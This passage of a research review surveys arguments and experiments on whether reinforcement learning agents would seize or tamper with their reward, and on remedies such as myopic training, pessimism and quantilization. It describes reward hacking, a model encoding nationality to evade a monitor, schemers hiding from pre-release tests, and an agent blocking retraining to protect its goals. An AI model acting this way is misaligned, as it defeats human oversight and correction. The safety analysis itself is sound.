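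In their version of the rocks and diamonds grid, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. An ordinary learner learns to use the switch and push rocks. The modified learner first trains on a grid without the switch, where it comes to value diamonds. It therefore gives a low score to the copy of itself that pushes rocks, and does not learn from the new reward. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the modified learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners hacked the observed reward.

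It isn't clear how much of this success comes from comparing the two futures. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the comparison and froze the reward model from the practice phase, the agent still matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The agent failed badly where the frozen model contained errors, so the comparison does help, but it made training on the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

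The practice phase matters more. In the task where the researchers varied the length of practice, the method did no better than ordinary learning when they left practice out. The method also doesn't correct mistakes in the practice rewards. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a well-known agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the race. An agent that had learned to value boosts in practice would not treat that behavior as a mistake.

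In one task, which closely resembles the delusion box, an agent has to water tomatoes, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked only when the researchers scored the two futures with a model of the world that the bucket did not affect. This is the condition Everitt and colleagues identified, which the researchers met by supplying the model themselves. The experiments also concern agents that stumble on a hack and then learn to repeat it, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that could plan the hack in advance.

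### Short horizons

An agent that ignores everything after the next few minutes gains little by securing its reward for years, so steps 4 and 5 of the chain fail. However, the agent may still seize whatever reward it can within those minutes, and much useful work takes longer than that.

In *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter address the first difficulty by running the agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can act only by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The agent maximizes reward for the current episode only, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

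The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the agent has received all the rewards it cares about, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world, even if it knew exactly how. To learn its job, it lets a human mentor take control for some episodes, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the probability of the mentor taking control falls to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent starts with.

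The diagram of this setup has no path from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. They warn that this isn't enough, because the agent acts on its own model, which could contain a path that reality lacks. It might adopt a proximal model and trick the operator into arranging for someone to change the reward stored in the computer's memory. The memory penalty described earlier is meant to suppress such models. If the penalty is severe enough, the agent will very probably settle on harmless models eventually. The proof doesn't cover the time before that. They argue only informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

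Inside the room the agent still wants reward, and it does best by giving answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider this tolerable because people can survive the errors and learn from them, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best case against its last proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets full reward, and it would have no reason to call the damage off because it doesn't care about the outside world. They reply that the operator can defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator recognizes the threat and stays calm, but the agent can also act through an operator who doesn't know he is helping it.

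The algorithm also could not be run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Even a practical version could only do jobs that fit into one conversation in a locked room.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addressed the second difficulty, that a myopic agent doesn't look far enough ahead to do useful work. Its method trains a model to maximize only the reward for its next step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, so the foresight comes from the overseer. Training gives the model no reason to start a sequence of steps that would bring high reward in a way the overseer doesn't understand.

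The clearest test of tampering in "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" is a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learns to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, for twice the reward. An agent with a one-step horizon and good guidance pushes in a single box, as intended.

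The other tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. In one, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite without a monitor catching it, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. Under the myopic method, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

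Even with this protection, the model can still cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that checks for the expected test cases and prints the answers. The overseer also has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based the approval on what happened after a frozen model finished the task, nationality again influenced the loan decisions. The method also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that had acquired long-term aims in some other way could still pursue them.

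This training method also makes models less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have scored the move badly, so a model trained this way would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for systems whose plans people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

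In the camera grid, the overseer's guidance came from a formula. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a program that had to learn what to approve. In the original researchers' released results, the hacking rate was 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under the myopic method, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned so little. The pilot therefore leaves open whether a realistic overseer can prevent hacking and still produce the intended behavior reliably.

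### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

Another way to stop the agent from seizing control of its reward is to change how it handles uncertainty. An ordinary reward maximizer averages over its hypotheses, so a small chance of a huge gain can outweigh a likely small loss. A pessimistic agent scores each plan by its worst result under any hypothesis the agent considers plausible.

The agent in the earlier example earns 0.5 a step, gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and holds up the sheet of paper if its horizon exceeds 99 steps. A pessimistic agent in the same position values the test at −0.5 under the distal model and much more highly under the proximal one. It acts on the lower value, so it goes back to work however long its horizon is.

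That calculation stops working if a misread digit has already refuted the distal model. The agent then needs another hypothesis on which tampering ends badly, such as one in which touching the camera permanently cuts off all reward. An agent that has never touched the camera has no experience that contradicts this hypothesis. Unlike Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent, a pessimist needs only to take the hypothesis seriously.

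Cohen and Hutter described an idealized agent of this type in their 2020 paper on pessimism. A single parameter sets how many hypotheses the agent takes into account. They show that, under an assumption about those hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an event of a kind that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. Because the agent hardly explores, it sometimes defers to a human mentor. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and defers less and less often.

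Taking over the world would be unprecedented, but so would many things people want from advanced AI, such as a new kind of medical treatment. The more hypotheses the agent takes seriously, the more of these useful things it will avoid. Such an agent is also hard to build. Asked on the podcast Hear This Idea to name a problem he was stuck on, Cohen said he had been trying to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice, and that "something's not working".

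### Staying close to trusted behavior

The remaining designs weaken step 1, the assumption that the agent maximizes. Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers* proposes quantilization, which starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans competent workers would come up with. The agent ranks these by expected reward and draws one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the workers, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

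Drawing from the best 1% of plans guarantees a limit on risk, because it makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the agent copied the workers. If one worker in a million would cover the camera, the agent will do so with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, however much reward it would bring. In general, an agent that draws from the best fraction q of plans causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of one that copies the workers.

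This bound applies to a single draw. If the agent draws afresh from the best 1% at each of three moves, a three-move scheme can become 100 × 100 × 100 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million scheme could become certain. The agent must therefore choose whole plans, and someone has to supply a trusted distribution of them. The agent will also almost never find a plan that the workers would almost never think of, however good it is.

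An agent could also imitate people. Its training rewards it for predicting what a person would do next, which Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea could be called a very myopic form of reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator pursuing its own goals. The drawback of imitation is that a faithful imitator is only as good at a job as the person it copies, though it may be faster and cheaper to run in large numbers.

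Developers who want more than that can let the agent seek reward while penalizing it for straying from the imitator. The usual penalty is a constant λ times a measure of how improbable the agent's behavior would be for the imitator. Suppose the imitator would cover the camera with a probability of one in a million. The penalty for covering it with certainty is then λ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ, which is 138 when λ = 10. If the card stays up by itself and brings in an extra 0.5 a step, the extra reward exceeds the penalty after 277 steps. A fixed penalty can therefore restrain an agent with a short horizon but fail with a longer one, whereas the quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on the reward.

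*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a toy world in which an agent can do its own task or bring water to thirsty people. If the agent weighs harm to others against its own reward, a large enough reward can outweigh the harm. A veto that removes harmful actions from the agent's options prevents this, however large the reward. The guarantee holds only if the model of each action's consequences is correct and the agent cannot alter the veto, and these conditions might not hold for a capable agent in the real world.

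A stronger penalty can also rule out the improvements designers want, as experiments by Opryshko and colleagues show. They compared a safe starting policy, a better policy trained on the true reward, and one that hacks. Suppose these earn observed rewards of 10, 20 and 60, the last two lie at distances of 5 and 10 from the starting policy, and the penalty is λ times the distance. The better policy beats the starting one only if λ is below (20 − 10)/5 = 2, but it beats the hack only if λ is above (60 − 20)/(10 − 5) = 8, so no value of λ works. On the rocks and diamonds grid, they found no suitable value in any of ten runs under any of four comparison setups. In a task with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, a suitable value existed in all ten runs under two of the setups and in about half of them under the other two. A penalty works when the hack lies much further from the starting policy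 than the improvement does, and designers can't count on that.

### Whether developers would use them

In the talk abstract *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists pessimism, human imitation and myopia among the ways to solve the problem. But Cohen adds that they "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability", and infers that countries will have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. A company that accepts a weaker product for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

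The word "unavoidably" seems fair for these three. Each keeps the agent away from plans that people have not shown it or cannot follow, and some of those plans would be excellent. The word applies less clearly to agents that judge the future by their current reward function or by their beliefs. In the small experiments of 2026, such an agent took longer to train but lost little else. The difficulty is that it may not be possible to build one for tasks more complicated than the tomato task.

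Cohen's 2022 essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* claims that, of the main safety proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind, only those that amount to myopic agents or to agents held tightly to an imitation of humans avoid the problem. Cohen gave at most a 5% chance that fewer than ten developers would ever run dangerously advanced agents that plan over the long term, counting only developers who want more than imitations of humans and believe that almost any design is safe. Cohen also concedes that an agent with no reason to seek power might do so anyway because its training produced a flawed policy, and thinks it hard to be more than 97% confident that this won't happen.

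LawZero's staff profile *Michael Cohen* describes most of Cohen's research as a search for agents that violate the argument's assumptions, "with some success". Cohen's work therefore treats the argument as applying only to agents that plan far ahead, using a learned model, to maximize a signal they can come to control. Other agents could be just as intelligent, at least in theory, so capability alone doesn't determine whether the argument applies.

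## Whether reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward

Hutter defined AIXI to maximize reward, but nobody writes goals into a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until it behaves in ways that earn more reward, and whatever goals it ends up with are a by-product. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward probably won't be the main goal. If he is right, the first step of the argument is false for most agents that people train.

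In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task and getting no reward. The parcel robot would be one if it chose a score of 1 in a depot full of unsorted parcels over a score of 0 in a tidy depot. Turner expects capable agents to care about reward a little, as some people do, but to care more about other things.

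### What an update strengthens

The argument starts from what reward does during training. A note that Turner added in September 2023 limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the world. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the program takes an action a in a situation s, receives a reward r, and changes each weight θ by

α × r × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor measures how much more likely the action would have been if the weight were slightly larger. A positive reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network favored the action.

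Suppose the robot can lift a parcel or wait, and three signals in its network can affect the choice. One is active when a parcel is in view, one when the wall is blue, and one when the network predicts that lifting will raise the score. The weights of the active signals add up to z, and the robot lifts with probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For this rule, the last factor in the formula is 1 − P for each active signal and 0 for each inactive one.

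All three weights start at 0, so the robot lifts half the time. It lifts a parcel in a blue room and gets a reward of 1. With α = 1, the parcel weight and the blue-wall weight each rise by 0.5. The third weight stays at 0 if the network made no prediction about the score. The robot now lifts with probability 0.73 in the same room, and 0.82 after a second reward. The reward determined the size of these changes, but the robot hasn't acquired a desire for reward.

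Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests pleasure. A robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can may come to understand that the button causes the updates. But the updates have strengthened its habits of finding and grabbing trash, and it has never acted for the sake of an update, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. An interviewer on Hear This Idea compared training to breeding dogs. A breeder can pick the best performer from each litter without any of the dogs learning that there is a competition.

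Several goals can survive this process because training on reward can't distinguish between things that always occur together. The parcel weight and the blue-wall weight received identical updates, although the designers cared only about parcels. Turner argues more generally that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward. The same training could produce a robot that wants sorted parcels, one that wants an approving supervisor or one that wants a high number, all with the same training record.

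Training can produce a reward optimizer if the agent already thinks about reward. Turner's example is a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The pleasure strengthens that thought along with the others, and the person becomes slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. When asked why an early-stage agent wouldn't have such thoughts, Turner replied by asking why it wouldn't think about the wall being blue, apparently meaning that there is no particular reason to expect either thought.

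Turner conceded in 2025 that this reply had overlooked language models. They learn from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may well already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. The comparison with the wall is also weaker if the robot works in 100 rooms of different colors, because the weight for each color gets an update on about 1% of tasks, while the weight for a prediction of reward could get one on every task. The weight for the sight of a parcel could too, so varying the colors rules out the blue wall but doesn't favor reward over parcels.

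Theorems also guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. Turner points out that if this described people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make them travel there to take it. The theorems need conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. And a robot that has never held a card in front of its camera has not been updated by the reward that doing so would bring.

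That reply covers only tampering that an agent has to discover by chance. An agent that plans with a model can predict the effect of the card without trying it. Turner grants that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that any real trained system becomes more like AIXI as it improves. *Reward is not the optimization target* has not settled the matter even for ordinary algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target of a broad range of these algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments.

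### What unfamiliar games require

Cohen's 2022 reply returned to the example of the unfamiliar video games, which an agent can play well only by using its score to learn what counts as success. On Twitter, his critics answered that, like people, the agent would start with some idea of what success in a game looks like and adjust it. Cohen replied that when the score measures success, looking for the cause of success is the same as looking for the cause of reward. He added that an agent that has found this strategy effective in new games should try it elsewhere, where it would also work.

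Suppose each game has ten buttons, and one of them, chosen at random, gives a point whenever the agent presses it. Over fifty rounds, an agent that ignores the score averages 5 points. An agent that tries the buttons one by one and stays with the first that works wastes 4.5 rounds on average and earns 45.5 points. No habit carried over from earlier games can match this, because the winning button changes from game to game. Cohen is right that the score has to guide what the agent does.

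However, the winning strategy is only to repeat what worked and otherwise try the next button. It contains no hypotheses about where the score comes from, so an agent following it would never think of covering a camera. But if one of the buttons happened to cover the camera and bring a point, the agent would keep pressing it.

Harder games need a more general method, and Cohen's argument seems stronger the more varied the games are. Cohen also told the podcast Hear This Idea that his argument doesn't depend on the word "reward". An agent that learns its goal as it goes along must treat some of its observations as evidence about that goal, and it can interfere with those observations because they reach it physically. For example, a chatbot might learn to treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as success, which would give it a reason to consider changing what its microphone picks up.

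The inference from games to everything else is weaker. Suppose the robot's sorting habits already earn 0.9 a minute, and deliberately seeking reward would also lead it to sort parcels and earn the same amount. Training then creates no pressure to replace the habits, and thinking about reward takes extra time. The robot could pursue its score in games and ignore it in the depot. But if the digit-reader makes mistakes that the robot could exploit to earn 1 a minute, deliberately seeking reward earns more than the habits do, and training strengthens it. So Cohen's conclusion depends on how often training offers reward that an agent can get only by thinking about reward.

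Part of the dispute is about words. Where Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win, Cohen says it believes that reward comes from winning, and he regards these as two descriptions of the same program. Cohen prefers his own because it shows how strong a bias the program needs against every other explanation of its reward. In his view, Turner and Pope are right that an agent may entertain the distal model, on which reward depends on the task itself, but wrong to assume that it will entertain no other. (Quintin Pope is a researcher whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay.)

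This misses part of Turner's case. The trash robot knows that the button causes the updates, so it has the proximal hypothesis but no motive to act on it.

### Why people refuse drugs

A commenter on Cohen's essay made the same objection with the example of a monk. The monk knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced, but he refuses them because he also knows they would shift his goals toward the drug and away from things he cares about, such as seeing other people smile. Turner explains in a similar way why most people don't wirehead. They have learned to care about things such as dogs, and don't want to become someone who cares only about stimulation.

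Cohen answered that people aren't good evidence, because reward is not the only source of their goals. Most people remember being attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so they can't have learned this desire from past rewards. If many human goals evolved and are innate, people have no particular reason to pursue reward at all costs. Cohen also suspects that people have innate defenses against shortcuts to pleasure. Someone who is already full could chew food for the taste and spit it out, but most people find this disgusting and, above all, pointless.

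The commenter replied that Cohen had misdescribed his opponents' theory of the brain, which includes hard-coded reward circuits as well as a kind of learning that doesn't use reward. Steven Byrnes studies how an AI that worked like the human brain might behave. His *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) identifies innate drives with the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. On this view, Cohen can't explain people's indifference to reward just by saying that their drives are innate. Early attraction is still hard to explain by past reward alone, unless simply looking at someone is rewarding.

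Byrnes explains the monk differently. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he distinguishes the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan would be. People use the value function to choose plans. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug avoids it because their value function scores taking it badly, even though their reward function would score it highly if they took it. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function. For example, a person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant.

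The value function changes only after experience, and then it can change quickly. Suppose the robot values sorting at 0.9 and holding up a card at −0.5, and each experience moves a value halfway toward the reward received. Holding up the card would bring a reward of 1, but the robot never tries it, so the card's value stays at −0.5. If someone repeatedly forces the robot to hold up the card, that value rises to 0.25, then to 0.63, 0.81 and 0.91, so after four trials the robot prefers the card to sorting.

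In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this kind of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of never having smoked for fear of becoming addicted. But he warns that learning steadily pushes an agent's desires toward the reward function, including its mistakes. *Reward button alignment* (2025) applies this to an AI that gets reward when a person presses a button. Telling the AI about the button would not make it want the button pressed; it would first have to receive the reward a few times. After that, Byrnes expects it to work hard for more, and to seize the button and probably wipe out humanity once it could.

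A commenter objected that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts have many other drives competing with that desire, whereas a developer following this plan would first turn off the AI's other drives. Byrnes therefore agrees with Turner about an agent that knows of a shortcut but has never experienced it, and largely agrees with Cohen about one that has. This also fits Turner's advice to keep the button away from the AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do to its goals. By then, the AI must already have goals that give it a reason to refuse.

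Turner also draws on evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their goal, so selecting agents for something doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it. Cohen accepted on Hear This Idea that a poor selection process can fail in this way, but he expects reinforcement learning to discard low-reward policies much faster than evolution does. Evolution also selects only on lives people have actually lived, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough for evolution to adapt people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in situations that have never occurred.

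Training in a learned simulation is a good answer to the point about exploration. If a simulated depot correctly predicts that a card in front of the camera brings a reward of 1, training in the simulation will reinforce holding up the card before the real robot has touched one. Such an algorithm also falls outside the limits Turner set in 2023, because it learns a model of the world.

### Reward as an end and as a means

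An agent may want reward as an end or as a means, just as a person may want money for its own sake or to pay for a house. Cohen argues that the difference doesn't matter here, as long as the agent is trying to maximize its reward. Similarly, anyone could predict that Edward Snowden would probably be caught and jailed if he tried to enter the White House, without knowing why he wanted to get in.

This holds only while reward remains the best means to whatever the agent wants. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe an experiment that distinguishes some of the motives. Developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward for its own sake will accept, even though it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency before deploying it. An AI that mainly wants its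 current motives to keep influencing its behavior will refuse, so that those motives stay hidden.

An agent could also seize the source of its reward without wanting reward. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Pope says an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. He classes this as seeking power rather than reward.

Suppose the parcel robot cares only about sorted parcels and sorts 500 a day. It learns that the next round of training has a 10% chance of making it care about something else, in which case it would stop sorting. That risk reduces its expected output by 50 parcels a day, so it has a reason to take the keyboard away from the supervisor. A reward maximizer would take the keyboard too, but would then use it to type 1s. The parcel-sorter would be content to stop the updates and never receive another reward.

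Even if Turner is right about reward, some later steps of the argument may still follow. The "realistic" agents that Everitt and colleagues described in 2016 protect their goals, whatever those goals are. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls goal protection a very strong default, but not inevitable. For example, a man in the middle of a years-long disarmament project would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Yet people often welcome gradual changes in what they want and think of them as growing wiser.

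Pope's argument also requires an agent that cares about the future. A robot with only a habit of lifting whatever parcel is in front of it has no plan for an update to disrupt. Turner's essay allows for both such habits and agents that intelligently pursue a tidy depot, but only those agents have a reason to guard the keyboard.

### Which motives training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris try to compare the candidates systematically. They start from the principle that training gives more influence to patterns of thought when the behavior they produce causes them to be selected. In their example, a coding model earns reward for the tests its program passes, plus a score from another model that judges its work. Three broad kinds of motive can do equally well in this training but lead to different behavior later. The first is wanting reward or something closely tied to being selected, which corresponds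 to two rows of the table.

| Motive | What the AI wants | Likely behavior once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward itself | Acts as though it might still be in training |
| Influence-seeking | Continued influence over what the model does | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| Scheming | Some long-term goal, with influence as a means to it | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A kludge, or patchwork, of motives | Many narrower things that brought reward | Depends on the patchwork, and may resemble training |

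Because rewards contain mistakes, a model that pursues what the developers intended usually doesn't earn the maximum reward. If 5 of 100 coding tests are wrong, a model that aims only to write correct code passes 95, while one that pursues reward passes all 100.

Which motive dominates after training depends on how likely each was at the start as well as on how much reward it earns, and some patterns start out much more likely than others. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this starting likelihood to a prior in Bayesian reasoning. As a crude illustration, suppose each round of training multiplies a pattern's share of behavior by the reward it earns. If reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against the intended motive, the two are even after 135 rounds. After 50 rounds the odds are still 77 to 1 in favor of the intended motive, so a developer who stops there gets a model that mostly behaves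 as intended. If the tests contain no mistakes, both motives earn 100 and the odds never change.

Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences on these starting odds. Simplicity may favor reward-seeking and scheming, because one general motive can replace many special ones. Redwood Research also calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The number of possible goals favors scheming, since a vast number of long-term goals would lead an AI to behave well in training. A bias toward fast computation favors a patchwork of habits. A schemer that only pursues reward in training might lose its original goal from disuse and come to value reward for its own sake.

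The order of events during training can also matter. If a model is penalized early on for a crude trick, it may never try the subtler version that would have received more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think this dependence is plausible and admit that their model would then predict little. The idea is close to Turner's picture, in which an agent's early goals keep it away from the button. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it explores first.

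Training on varied tasks, however, favors reward-seeking. When a model has no habit for a new kind of task but can tell what would earn reward, training strengthens its general motive to seek reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) puts this into equations. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a skill specific to the task. Practice improves both, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. In simulations, reward-seeking tends to become dominant once the tasks are varied enough, provided that it gives better results on average at first and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be.

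This supports Cohen's intuition about games, although the result depends heavily on its conditions. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. One commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety in training may favor general skills without specifically favoring reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. Direct measurements of reward-seeking in language models are better evidence than these toy models.

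Developers also affect the odds that a released model pursues reward, because they test models before release and retrain those whose behavior they dislike. These tests can easily catch an AI that accepts every honest offer of reward for bad behavior. A schemer that wants to be released is harder to catch, so careless testing could remove the reward-seekers and leave schemers, which would be worse.

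Byrnes is more pessimistic about what selection produces. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function based only on behavior can't penalize a lie that nobody detects. He therefore expects training to produce an AI that avoids getting caught. Such an AI could hide what it does and look for chances to gain power even if it didn't want reward for its own sake.

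Byrnes thinks human drives escape this problem because some of them respond to a person's thoughts. Most people would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens for a cup of bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know, because the thought of doing it is unpleasant. In his *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*, the pessimist admits to the optimist that behavior-based rewards look less obviously doomed for language models than for a brain-like AI.

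*Persona selection model* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a rival account of language models. It proposes that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, an assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Reward would then matter mainly by shaping that character. Anthropic does not claim to have originated the idea, and is unsure whether longer training also gives models goals that don't belong to the character.

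Mallen (2026) also qualifies the selection account in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, saying that it leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors, and AIs that share memories and communicate could change in similar ways after training. An agent might then reason its way toward or away from pursuing reward, whatever its training had favored.

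### Whether such agents act for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He argues that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead go further, and could reasonably be said to act for reasons. This bears on whether it makes sense to say that a program that adjusts weights wants anything.

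Much of the dispute follows this distinction. Turner's argument is strongest for a policy that reacts in ways shaped by past rewards, and Cohen's is strongest for an agent that looks ahead and compares outcomes. But an agent can look ahead for the sake of something other than reward, as the monk does when he refuses the drug and the robot does when it takes away the keyboard to protect its parcels.

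In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals in animals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. On his account, the mind uses a reward signal to estimate how good something is, much as it uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, and it tries to obtain what is good rather than the signal. An agent built like this would gain nothing by faking its reward, just as a walker gains nothing by wearing glasses that make a cliff edge look farther away. De Font Reaulx contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, which assumes that an agent tries to maximize the same signal it learns from.

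## How trained language models differ from the ideal agent

Even a language model that pursued reward would differ greatly from AIXI. To build a language model, developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, which is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. By 2026 they were running these models as agents that type commands, read the results and carry on for hours. The table lists six differences, along with the steps of the argument and the assumptions from Cohen and colleagues that each one weakens.

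| Ideal agent | Language model of 2026 | What the difference weakens | Is the gap closing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs every computable hypothesis | Has learned an approximate picture of the world | Step 2; assumptions 1 and 3 | Yes, as models master more varied tasks |
| Calculates the value of every plan | Follows a trained policy, often after reasoning in text | Step 3; assumption 2 | Yes |
| Lives one long life | Trains in separate episodes | Steps 4 and 5; assumption 4 | Partly, as tasks get longer |
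| Never stops learning | Usually has fixed weights once in use | Step 2; assumption 4 | Partly, through notes and retraining |
| Receives a reward at every step | Usually receives none after training | Steps 3 and 4 | Partly, where agents can see a score |
| Starts without experience | Starts from human text | Step 1, though it supports step 2 | No, but reinforcement learning adds to what the text taught |

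### What a capable agent must know about its surroundings

AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the possibility that reward depends on the camera. A neural network has only what it learned in training, which might include nothing about how its reward reaches it. The argument would then fail at step 2.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach sufficiently varied goals must have some knowledge of its environment. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a shelf and then finding it full, or a choice between two sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

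The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. The agent must turn left or right and then pull the lever 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds when the gate opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it succeeds when the gate opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. If it turns right when k is below about 70 and left when k is higher, the researchers can infer that the gate opens about 70% of the time.

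If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error bound for a perfect agent with P = 0.5 is 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the bound is 0.14 at a depth of 51. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

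The original proof covers only agents that see the whole state of their environment and never choose at random. Language models usually see only a small part of their environment, and developers often have them choose words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions, though its proof for randomized agents requires a failure rate below one half.

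These theorems support step 2, but only for the parts of the world that the agent's goals involve. The proof uses goals about a lever to recover what the agent knows about that lever. A robot that is good only at goals about parcels need not know anything about its camera. But a model that administers computers has to be good at goals involving files, programs and test scripts, which developers also use to build automatic graders. The bound is also weak for rare events. If a trick works once in a thousand attempts, the bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.006, which is larger than the trick's probability of 0.001, so even a perfect agent could treat the trick as impossible.

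The theorems don't support step 1. The environment in the proof contains no reward, and the goal comes from outside. An agent that knows how to cover a camera when asked can use the same knowledge to keep the camera clear. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

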